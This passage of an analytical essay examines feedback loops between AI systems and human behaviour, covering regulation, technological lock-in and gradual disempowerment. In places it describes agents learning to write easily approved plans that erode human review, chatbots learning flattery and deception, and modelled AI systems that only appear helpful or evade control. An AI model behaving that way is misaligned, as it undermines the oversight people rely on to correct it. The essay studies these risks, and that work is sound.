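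Lawmakers are also starting to regulate the systems themselves. *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a report by 정 and 신 for the Korean broadcaster SBS, describes an Australian bill that passed the lower house in October 2026. The bill would require platforms to protect children from harmful features such as recommendation algorithms, endless scrolling and like counts. It also covers AI chatbots that encourage children to depend on them emotionally. An age limit removes some people from a loop, and rules like these could lower its gain for the children who remain.

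Courts have both helped and hindered such efforts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle a case over addictive features, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026). But courts have struck down or delayed many American state laws on children's access. In Australia, opponents of the under-16 social media ban argue before the High Court that it violates the right to political communication, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

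Stricter enforcement would also have drawbacks. According to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*, the researchers Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd argue that tougher age checks could force more people to hand over identity documents and push young users towards less moderated parts of the internet.

### Rules and warnings about AI itself

China introduced rules on human-like AI services in July 2026, which fits Jedlička's view that the Communist Party can control deployment more tightly than other governments. Binding rules force companies to change what they offer. But in Australia the number of accounts fell much more than actual use did, and the number of AI companions that Chinese companies withdraw would likewise be a poor measure of how much people still rely on AI for company.

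Some AI company staff and executives also called for slower development in 2026, and met political resistance. Their calls don't fit well with Jedlička's expectation that people whose livelihoods depend on AI will defend its expansion. But such calls slow the loops only when a company trains or releases less than it otherwise would. A company that does this alone is in the same position as the architect who held out while her rival adopted AI.

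### How a brake can wear out

Defenders of premise 3 can accept that people resist but expect that resistance to weaken. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses force as AI becomes able to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička reads them, assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off any revolution. Jedlička himself notes that AI companies can use their power to influence lawmakers.

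Attention can wear out in a similar way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Developers often make an agent ask for the user's approval before it acts, but after approving many routine steps, users tend to stop reading what they approve. If the developer treats these approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Users would then read the next plans even less carefully, and the approval step meant to restrain the agent would become part of a self-reinforcing loop.

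Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop but did not test it. Some evidence supports its parts. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them, and developers at the software company reviewed a smaller share of its code as output grew. But no study has followed the full cycle from careless approval to a worse agent and back to more careless approval.

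People might also adapt to AI agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

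A safeguard can also fail because nobody has enough reason to maintain it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that compete to be copied and deployed. Helpful systems are at a disadvantage because they give up some resources to serve people. But systems built on the same technology sometimes fail together, and people can choose which ones to restore. If people favour the helpful ones, being helpful can become an advantage.

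However, finding out which systems are helpful takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. As fewer people check, helpfulness is rewarded less, systems become less helpful, and checking becomes less worthwhile for those who still do it. Even if people who check get some extra benefit, checking survives only if enough others already do it.

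Growth in the number of AI systems can also weaken the brake. Suppose people can restore 1,000 systems a year. That is half of 2,000 systems but only a twentieth of 20,000. If their number can keep growing without human help, the advantage of being helpful may eventually disappear.

Lo and Zhao also find that if people cannot judge AI systems accurately, harsher penalties may favour systems that only appear helpful or that evade control. Even genuine helpfulness can erode after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how fast any of this would happen.

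A brake on a loop may be useless if it comes too late. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.2 and a new law lowers it to 0.8. If the law works from the start, the total change levels off at 5 times the first change. If it takes effect after 12 passes through the loop, the total levels off at about 84 times the first change, and after 24 passes, at about 790 times. The law eventually stops the growth in each case, but it does not undo the change that has already happened.

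The time available to correct a loop depends on how long each pass through it takes and how soon people notice a problem. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. Australia's age limit for social media took effect a year after parliament passed it, when social media had long been part of children's lives.

An effective brake therefore has to meet four conditions:

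1. It brings the net gain below 1, even after counting any activity that moves elsewhere.
2. It takes effect before the loop has caused more change than people can tolerate or undo.
3. It keeps working if people's skill, attention or political influence declines.
4. Enough people or organisations have their own reasons to maintain it.

The Australian age limit does fairly well on the last two, because it does not rely on children's self-control and most adults support it. But it came late, and nobody has shown that it lowers the gain enough. RAND recommends a minimum level of human participation in some decisions. Such a rule would stay in force without anyone's attention, but it would not mean much unless the people taking part were attentive. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a cap on the accuracy of AI advice, which would avoid that problem, but AI companies would have strong reasons to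 oppose it.

### Friction, practice and exit

Designers can build checks into the tools to slow these loops. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "reasoning probes", which ask people to give their reasons before they approve an important action. An agent that is about to delete customer records might first ask, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The user may then realise that she never checked whether a backup exists. Another version asks users to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not sway them.

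Probes take effect immediately, but they depend on the user's attention, which the loop gradually reduces. A tired user can type "looks fine" each time or ask another AI to write the reasons. Mitchell and colleagues did not test probes on agents. Some evidence suggests that brief reflection can help. In one experiment, participants who wrote down why they might be wrong about an algorithm stopped tailoring their answers to it. However, they reflected only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether reflection still helps when people repeat it many times in a working day.

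A company that adds probes could also lose customers to one that doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. Employers have a better reason to insist on probes, because they pay for the mistakes their employees carelessly approve.

Other measures keep working when an individual's judgement is failing. An employer can enforce breaks, move people between tasks, plant known errors to see who catches them, or stop people from giving approvals they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets that reward sheer output, which would have meant dropping the software company's goal of doubling productivity. They acknowledge that monitoring how people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law. If an employer tracks how long each approval takes,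 reviewers can leave the window open while they do something else.

Scheduled practice without AI targets the cycle of falling skill more directly. Organisations would require people to do some of their work unaided, so that someone always understands it well enough to judge the AI. This doesn't depend on users noticing their skills are fading, but it has to start before the skills are gone.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did not test scheduled practice without the software, but its results suggest how such practice might affect patients. After the less experienced doctors stopped using the software, the share of colonoscopies in which they found polyps fell by about 3 percentage points. If the software caused that whole difference, performing 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies unaided would lead to missed polyps in about three patients. The experienced doctors did about as well without the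 software, so they could practise with little risk to patients. Trainees might do better to practise on recorded procedures, where a mistake harms nobody. A proper test would assign some doctors to regular unaided practice and compare their skills with those of doctors who always use the software.

Practising without AI tools also helps people stay able to give them up. A driver may be free to delete her navigation app, but that freedom is of little use if she can no longer find her way home without it. Giving up a tool may not undo its earlier effects, just as users of X kept following the accounts that its algorithm had led them to.

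People who leave social media alone can be left out, however easy it is to leave, so they need a way to leave together. For example, a school could invite pupils to promise to delete an app if two-thirds of their year group promise the same, so that nobody has to go first. This could be tested cheaply. It would not help a worker whose employer requires her to use AI, because she cannot stop using it without leaving her job.

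## How this differs from ordinary technology adoption

Older technologies changed how people lived and then became very hard to give up. Many people could not keep their jobs without a car or a phone, whether or not they like having one, and a worker who cannot give up AI without leaving her job is in a similar position. This is a strong case against Premise 5, which is that optimisation loops between AI and human behaviour differ from ordinary technology adoption.

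### How a small lead becomes permanent

Some products become more valuable as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. A messaging app is more useful when more friends have it, and a railway benefits from using the same track gauge as connecting railways, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models what happens when two such technologies compete.

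Suppose people choose between an old messaging app and a new one. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each keeps the app they pick. Half of them prefer the old app by 10 units when both apps have equally many users, and the other half prefer the new one by 10. Each user adds 0.5 units to an app's value for everyone who arrives later. Someone who prefers the old app will then pick the new one only if

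0.5 × (users of the new app − users of the old app) > 10,

which means that the new app must be more than 20 users ahead. In general, the threshold is the preference gap divided by the gain from each extra user, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains.

Once the new app is 21 users ahead, even people who prefer the old one choose the new one, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for the old app if it gets 21 ahead. Until then, each new user is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. One app is practically certain to win eventually, which takes 441 new users on average. An early lead of only 7 users raises an app's chance of winning from one half to two thirds, and that lead could come from something as trivial as which office happened to buy phones first.

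The product that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone initially values app A at 10 units and app B at zero, and each new user would add 0.1 units to A's value or 0.5 to B's. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after her. After 1,000 choices, A is worth 110 units to the next person, while B would have been worth 500 with the same number of users. Everyone has chosen the best app available to them at the time. A subsidy for B would now have to exceed 110 units to attract even one user.

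An earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), also describes when lock-in does not happen. If a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are taken, rivals share the market and early accidents stop mattering. Rivals can also coexist if the benefit of extra users eventually runs out. In the model nobody ever switches, so its leads are more secure than real ones. The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of increasing returns, but Myspace had been the larger network for years before Facebook overtook it.

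### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account (*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, 1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington bought the rights in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Engineers soon built typewriters without typebars, some with a keyboard whose main row could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY as well.

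David attributes this to touch typing, which typists first learned on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Three conditions then reinforced one another. Typists needed machines that matched their training. Each additional QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers, who could change keyboards cheaply, adapted their machines to typists' habits. This resembles the mutual adjustment in premise 1, but it happened without AI.

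David also argues that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reply that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. In *Typing Errors* (1996), published in *Reason*, they describe how 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards in the Navy study became 75 percent faster, while 18 retrained on QWERTY became only 28 percent faster. But the study compared the first and last tests of the Dvorak group with each other, while for the QWERTY group it compared the averages of the first four and last four tests, which hid much of that group's progress. Dvorak, who held the patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher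 reported that Dvorak had conducted this one himself.

Laboratory evidence also counts against David. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments in which Hossain and Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. However, an experiment can hardly reproduce the years of practice a typist would lose by switching. On the other side, Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) found strong evidence that specific historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's path.

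Both findings can be true, because a keyboard can owe its success to accidents and still be about as good as any other. The hands of the clock in Florence's cathedral turn anticlockwise, a convention that Arthur says disappeared after about 1550, and nobody is worse off because clockwise became the standard. Human agency depends less on whether QWERTY is the best keyboard than on whether people can realistically use another one. Today they can, because any computer can switch layouts, and someone who learns Dvorak will be less fluent for some weeks but won't lose friends or job offers over it.

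### Momentum and radical monopoly

Large technical systems are harder to abandon than a keyboard. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electricity networks, used the term "technological momentum" for the way such systems become harder to change as they age. A young network is easy to shape because its engineers can still choose voltages, customers and owners. Decades later, it has power stations to pay off, specialists trained to run it, laws written around it and factories that depend on it. By then, the network has more influence on society than society has on it. Hughes thought momentum could still be overcome, and pointed out that American carmakers moved to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970, once pressure came from several directions at once.

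The social critic Ivan Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a situation in which people can no longer manage without a type of product, such as the car. Unlike an ordinary monopoly, it can arise even when many companies compete to sell the product. As more people drive, shops and workplaces move further apart, buses lose passengers and then routes, and fast traffic makes walking unpleasant. Each change gives more people a reason to drive.

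In the 1970s, Illich also estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That comes to less than five miles an hour, barely faster than walking. The calculation understates the car's usefulness in one way, since nobody could walk to a hospital 40 miles away in time, but hospitals are that far away partly because of cars.

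Job applicants may face something similar if they can choose any chatbot but cannot compete without one. That would be a real loss of options, but cars have already caused the same kind of loss. Lock-in therefore cannot establish premise 5, and defenders of the premise have to find another difference between AI and technologies such as cars and keyboards.

### Five possible differences

Defenders could point to five features:

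1. The technology adapts to each user.
2. It affects the judgement that people use to evaluate it.
3. It is so general that it leaves few areas of life untouched.
4. It changes faster than institutions can respond.
5. The changes it causes cannot be undone.

To show that a technology adapts to its users, rather than just storing their settings as a car seat does, researchers would need evidence that it treats a person differently because of what she did, and that she then behaves differently as a result. Recommenders meet the first condition by design, and the experiments on X's feed are evidence for the second. But supermarkets with loyalty cards have long done something similar. They choose coupons based on each customer's past purchases, see which ones she uses, and adjust the next batch. The coupons may lead her to buy more biscuits, but she can still tell whether she likes them, and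 she can shop elsewhere.

An effect on judgement is more worrying, because people normally have to notice that a technology is bad before they can correct it. One sign would be users missing errors they used to catch. Another would be users coming to rate a system more highly than similar non-users do, even when both groups see the same output and know how good it is. Glickman and Sharot's participants took on an AI system's bias, but nobody knows how long such effects last.

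Writing is the best counterexample. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes the god Theuth offering writing to an Egyptian king as a remedy for poor memory. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and that reading a great deal will make them seem wise without being so. He was partly right, since few people today can recite a long poem. But writing also improved people's judgement by letting them compare arguments side by side and check what someone had claimed. Almost everyone who now thinks the benefits outweigh the loss can read, so writing has influenced their judgement of it, though that does not make them wrong.

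Socrates also complains that a text gives the same answer whatever one asks it. An AI assistant can respond to questions, so a reader who doubts a claim can ask for the reasons. This may help her to think, but she may also end up relying on the assistant to check its own answer.

A technology's generality matters because the areas of life it leaves unaffected give people somewhere to practise without it and a basis for comparison. A student whose school scores her essays with software can still write for friends at home. If she uses the same software there too, she may have no unassisted writing to compare with her schoolwork. Researchers could test for this by counting the activities in a time-use survey in which people still regularly make decisions without AI. A technology can be general without influencing people's choices much. Electricity reaches nearly every room and workplace, but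 it does little to steer what people read, because a lamp lights any book equally well.

To test whether a technology outpaces institutions, researchers would compare how long it takes to remedy a problem after it is noticed with how long the product stays similar enough for the remedy to fit. Institutions were also slow to respond to older technologies. Ford launched the Model T in 1908, but the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. That rule still fits today's cars, whereas a rule about a particular chatbot feature may take effect after the company has replaced the feature. Some remedies do come quickly, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

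Finally, a change might be permanent. Researchers can test this by taking the technology away from some people and seeing which skills, habits and options return. They should also ask who would have to act to reverse the change, since it may take a government to move everyone at once. Arthur's 1983 paper opens with an island where drivers can use either side of the road, and once most of them choose one side, nobody can safely choose the other. Swedish drivers could not have switched sides individually, but parliament had the whole country switch to the right in September 1967, even though 83 percent of voters had voted to keep driving on the left in a 1955 referendum.

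Irreversible change is not unique to AI either. Sweden's drivers could switch to driving on the right because they still knew how to drive. Returning to a world without writing would be harder. People would have to rebuild the memory techniques of an oral culture with no living teachers, and modern states could not collect taxes in the meantime.

### Comparing five technologies

The table applies the five tests to writing, clocks, cars, social media feeds and today's AI assistants. Several of the scores are debatable.

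| | Adapts to each user | Affects judgement of itself | Leaves few areas untouched | Outpaces institutions | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | No: every reader gets the same text | Yes: literate people judge its value | Yes: law, science, trade and religion use it | No: it spread over many centuries | Yes: the older skills and teachers are gone |
| Clocks | No: everyone in a place shares one time | Partly: people learned to value work by the hour | Partly: they govern work, school and travel more than home life | No: public clocks spread over centuries | Mostly: shared schedules depend on them |
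| Cars | No: they respond to the driver but do not learn tastes | Slightly: long journeys come to seem normal | Partly: they affect travel and where people live and shop | Partly: safety rules came late but still fit | Partly: cities can restore other transport over decades |
| Social media feeds | Yes: each user sees a different ranking | Partly: they can shift some opinions, but many users still criticise them | Partly: they mostly affect news, leisure and friendship | Yes: platforms change them long before laws take effect | Partly: users can leave, but some habits remain |
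| AI assistants | Partly: they use the conversation and sometimes stored memories, but many users share a model | Partly: short experiments find effects, with little evidence that they last | Yes in principle: they can help with most tasks that involve language | Yes: companies release new models within months of each other | Unknown: they are too new |

Clocks had a mixed effect on factory workers' judgement. The historian E. P. Thompson described how people who had worked until a task was done came to sell their time by the hour. Some mill workers reported that managers lengthened the working day by putting the clock forward in the morning and back at night. Later generations of workers accepted that time was worth money, and used this idea to demand shorter days and extra pay for overtime. Clocks had changed how these workers thought about work, but the workers could still use that thinking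 to defend their interests.

None of the five features is enough by itself to make a technology the kind of threat that premise 5 describes, since loyalty cards, writing, electricity and cars each have at least one of them and are not such threats. Adding up the scores does not identify such threats either, because writing fully meets three of the tests, more than cars do, and most people regard it as one of humanity's great gains.

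AI may differ from ordinary technology because it can both adapt to each user and influence that user's judgement. A system that does both can learn from approval it helped to produce, so its users' satisfaction is no longer an independent check on it. A book can change its readers but cannot rewrite itself to suit each of them. A loyalty scheme can tailor its coupons to each shopper, but it does not have both features unless the coupons change what shoppers think good food is. If a technology does have both, rapid change makes it harder for outsiders to notice and correct a problem in time. How much people could lose then depends on how general the technology is and how hard its effects are to reverse.

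Even this combination has a partial precedent in commercial television. Networks measured what audiences watched and made more of it, and the programmes influenced what audiences wanted next. But a network adjusted one schedule for millions of people, usually over months, while a feed can adjust to one person within minutes. This is a difference of degree, but it would still be important if it pushed the loop gain above 1. Nobody has measured the gain for either television or feeds.

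Premise 5 is therefore plausible for social media feeds, which clearly adapt to each user and have some effect on judgement. It is less certain for AI assistants. The case would be stronger if assistants learned more from individual users over months, and if experiments showed that regular users became worse at recognising bad advice.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal". They oppose the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will soon escape human control.

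The essay's argument depends on how a technical advance comes to affect society. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, divides this process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to make use of them. A better model speeds up only part of this process. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to train its staff, connect its records and settle who is liable for mistakes.

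In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to influence the result. They expect the impact to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They stress that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable, and they acknowledge that AI companions and the effects of chatbot flattery surprised most observers.

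Their later statements take the same broad position. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and thinks people have a lot of collective agency in shaping it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit its pace more than technical progress does. They add that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

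If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, institutions have more time than the speed of new models suggests, which weakens one of the five differences. But slow adoption would not show that AI is normal in every respect. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually without being continuous with earlier ones. Cars also show that a normal technology can take away options over several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from July 2026 on the risk that businesses will become locked in to AI suppliers.

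Their account also fits some optimisation loops better than others. Procurement rules, lawyers and budgets slow a hospital's adoption of AI, but a lonely teenager can open a chatbot at night without any of these obstacles. Loops that involve private advice, friendship and taste can therefore spread much faster than those inside large organisations, and employers or professional bodies are less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

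### Wide use and deep dependence

The adoption figures show a similar divide. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported that it had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In US Census Bureau survey figures published by August 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, although adoption often speeds up once a technology is established.

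Many people may use AI without using it much. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, contrast the 40 percent of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours in which people used it. In a 40-hour week, that is between 12 and 84 minutes per worker on average. The survey dates from 2024, so the figures are probably higher now. A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that access matters less than how people use AI, but thought that Narayanan and Kapoor were underestimating its spread, partly because AI revenue has grown at some of the fastest rates on record. Revenue reflects heavy use better than a count of users does, but a company can also pay for more AI than its staff need.

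None of these figures measures dependence. A weekly count includes both the person who asks a chatbot for one recipe and the person who consults it before every difficult conversation with her husband. A survey of firms counts a firm whose marketing assistant drafts adverts with AI the same as a firm that could not serve its customers without it. Hours of use are also an unreliable guide, since someone who lives on the thirtieth floor may spend only four minutes a day in the lift but could hardly live there without it.

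To judge how dependent people are on AI, researchers would need to know how much worse they do without it, how quickly they recover, and whether they could refuse it in the first place. At the software company that set out to double its output, spending on AI rose steeply, but some developers never adopted the tools, so at least some people there could work without them.

If a popular chatbot stopped working for an afternoon, employers could record which tasks their staff finished anyway, which they postponed and which they did badly. This natural experiment would reveal missing skills, but not whether people could regain them. To test that, researchers could pay volunteers to go without AI for several months, as Bursztyn and colleagues offered to pay students to leave TikTok, and measure their unaided work at the start and at the end. If the volunteers soon did as well as people who had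 never relied on AI, their earlier use would have been heavy but easy to reverse. If they still struggled after months of practice, or lost work because clients expected the speed of AI-assisted work, even a modest number of such users would be stronger evidence of lock-in than 800 million weekly visits.

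## Whether it is a separate systemic risk from AI

Premise 6 is that the optimisation loop between AI and human behaviour is a separate systemic risk. It does not follow from premise 5, because a technology could differ from cars and clocks on all five criteria and still cause a familiar kind of harm. For example, workers who can no longer do their jobs without AI may have lost something important, but researchers may already study that loss under another name.

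Three tests help to decide whether a risk is separate:

1. It has its own cause.
2. It would remain even if people solved the other risks from AI.
3. It needs its own remedy.

The loop only partly passes the first test. Its distinctive cause is the mutual adjustment between people and AI systems. A faulty medical system or a hacker can harm patients without any such adjustment. But the forces that drive the adjustment also contribute to other AI risks. Job applicants adjust because they compete with each other, and competition also pushes AI companies to release unsafe models. Chatbots learn to flatter because developers train them to win people's approval, which can also teach them to deceive.

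### Would aligned AI still reduce agency?

AI safety researchers call a system "intent-aligned" if it tries to do what its user intends. A powerful system whose goals conflict with its users' intentions could take control away from people. The second test is whether people would still lose agency if every system were intent-aligned.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems aligned with people's intentions would still reduce human agency, because AI can change those intentions. A system that aims for people's approval can solve their problems, or it can lead them to want things that are easier to provide. The second strategy may take less effort, since people with a few simple goals are easier to predict. In the paper's example, an AI simplifies a mouse's world by removing the dangerous parts and many others, until the mouse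 has only the minimum it needs to survive.

People might not notice such a change. Mitelut and colleagues review psychological evidence that people can feel in control of events they did not cause, so a sense of control is a poor safeguard. But Mitelut and colleagues go too far in claiming that intent-aligned systems will converge on reducing agency. Krueger and colleagues found, using a simulated news service, that how strongly a system exploits an incentive to change its users depends on how engineers train it.

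Mitelut and colleagues define agency by the goals that will be open to a person in the future. If f(g) is how much a goal contributes to the person's long-term well-being, given their ability to achieve it, then their agency at time t is

Fₜ = f(g₁,ₜ) + f(g₂,ₜ) + … + f(gₖ,ₜ).

They score an action by adding up the values the goals would have afterwards, but multiply the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a weight, ζ. An agency-preserving AI would choose the action with the highest total of this score and the user's expected approval.

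Suppose a woman values music at 4, friendship at 3 and gardening at 3, for a total of 10. If an AI raised music to 12 and reduced the other two to 0, the total would rise to 12, so the gain in music would outweigh the complete loss of the others. Mitelut and colleagues introduce ζ to prevent this, but their formula doesn't, because any weight multiplied by zero is still zero and the score remains 12. Subtracting a penalty for each fall in value would work better. If every lost point cost one extra point, the score would be 12 − 6 = 6, which is lower than the 10 the AI would get by leaving her goals alone.

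Deciding who should assign these values is harder. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more of this evaluation, because people may be unable to foresee the effects of a superhuman system's actions. But an AI that judged which of the woman's goals were worth protecting would already have a great deal of control over her life. The researchers suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical standard. The Declaration would rule out slavery and censorship, but probably not a feed that slowly narrows someone's tastes.

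In their main simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four options that initially have the same average value to them. Random outside events change how much the person values each option, but over 10,000 choices the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it predicts the person will value most and slightly raises that option's value to the person. Each increase is 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ends up choosing a single option almost every time.

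Such small nudges can matter because random changes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If each random change moved a value up or down by one unit, 10,000 of them would typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. The same number of nudges in one direction, each 1/200 of a unit, would move it 50 units.

The simulated AI was honest, had exact information about the person's values and had no goals of its own. The person collected more reward with it than without it, so a satisfaction score would have shown an improvement. An AI given only the person's initial values still narrowed their choices, but less severely. Choices remained more varied when the researchers capped how far the AI could change any value.

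But the simulated person never gets bored or suspicious, so the model leaves out the counteracting feedback that premise 3 is about. The other three options also remain available throughout. The simulation therefore illustrates a preference shift more than a loss of options, and it can't show how often real systems cause such a shift.

One reply is that this AI isn't really aligned. Someone who asks for music recommendations does not intend to lose interest in everything else, so an aligned system would avoid causing that. Mitelut and colleagues answer that preserving agency must be a separate, primary goal, not just an implied part of the user's request. But they also say they would accept intent alignment if it included preserving people's long-term agency. For one person and one system, then, a better account of alignment could cover most of the problem.

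Even an AI that understood its user perfectly would not prevent losses that arise from how people affect each other. The two architects who love designing by hand would each still need their AI to produce ten pitches if the other's did, even if both AIs understood this preference. Similarly, in the model of knowledge collapse, the collapse happens even though each farmer receives accurate advice that serves them well. To prevent these losses, each AI would have to consider people other than its user. Mitelut and colleagues propose adding up an action's effects on the goals of everyone it might affect, but they accept that a perfect version may be impossible to compute. Such an AI would also be hard to sell, because few architects would pay for one that held back to protect a rival's options.

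The loop therefore passes the second test when people compete or depend on shared knowledge, but mostly fails it when one system steers one user.

### Gradual disempowerment, claim by claim

The closest established alternative to premise 6 also does not require misaligned AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could permanently lose influence over society even if developers succeeded in aligning individual systems. Their argument has six claims, some of which the argument about optimisation loops shares:

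| Gradual disempowerment | Optimisation loops |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human preferences, but not automatically | Shared: a job market or platform can drift away from what people want |
| People keep these systems on course explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought | Partly shared: a loop can also change what people choose |
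| Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people | Not required: people in a loop may work as much as ever |
| AI more effectively pursues any harmful outcomes that these systems already reward | Shared: a feed that maximises viewing time is an example |
| Problems in one system make the others worse | Not required: a loop can do harm within hiring alone |
| Humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe | A smaller loss is enough: people may lose real options but keep their income and votes |

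The claim about replacement is the most important difference. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and that labour's share of the economy has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People can buy coffee largely because they earn money by doing useful work. Governments also have a reason to listen to workers because they depend on their taxes. If AI did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to serve human needs, even if nobody intended this.

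An optimisation loop can reduce agency without replacing anyone. For example, a school might judge a teacher by her pupils' test scores. She uses AI to plan lessons that raise the scores, but other schools do the same, so hers raises its targets. After a few years she has no time for the discussions that made her want to teach. The school still needs and pays her, and politicians still want her vote. A count of decisive coalitions, as in the RAND model, might not change either. But she can no longer realistically teach in the way she thinks best.

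Replacement can also happen without a loop. A bank that replaces all its clerks with AI over a weekend has disempowered them before they could adjust to the AI. Neither risk is therefore just a part of the other, but they can overlap. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop that helps to cause replacement, in which people who expect AI to take over a task invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

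The two can also strengthen each other. Workers whom an employer can easily replace have less power to refuse a tool, and people who have lost their skills through using a tool are easier to replace. But Kulveit and colleagues have to show that replacement would outpace people's efforts to stop it, and Jedlička's critique of premise 3 applies to that claim too.

### The aristocrat objection

One objection in the paper's forum discussion was that people can lose relative power without becoming worse off. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power after industrialisation, but many of their descendants had better medicine, travel and heating than any eighteenth-century duke. Likewise, if humans' share of the economy fell from 100 to 10 percent while the economy grew fiftyfold, they would have five times as much as before.

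Kulveit and colleagues allow for this possibility. They use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich but lose economic influence, and "absolute disempowerment" for one in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses.

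The aristocrats also had advantages that people might lack in an economy run by AI. The industrialists who overtook them needed the same food and medicine, so markets kept supplying both groups. If the economy mostly served AI systems, producers might have much less reason to supply what humans need. Aristocrats could also join the industrialists by buying railway shares or marrying into industrialist families.

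The objection is stronger against measuring agency by people's share of power than against the argument about loops. An aristocrat who lost his influence in parliament could still decide how to spend his day. If a loop makes people richer and they can easily leave it, they may have lost very little. But doubling the teacher's salary would not give her back the option to teach as she thinks best.

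### When harms combine

Loops may matter most through their effects on other risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the build-up of smaller harms accumulative risk, as opposed to a decisive catastrophe such as a sudden AI takeover. These harms can leave a society unable to absorb a shock it would once have survived. A loop could contribute by reducing people's skills. If a cyberattack then disabled the AI systems at a region's hospitals, fewer doctors could manage without them.

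Adam Bales, also a philosopher, proposes a polycrisis model, in which AI contributes to several crises that make each other worse. For example, mass unemployment might reduce trust in government, which would make it harder for the government to deal with unemployment. The harms need not share a single cause, and none has to be catastrophic on its own.

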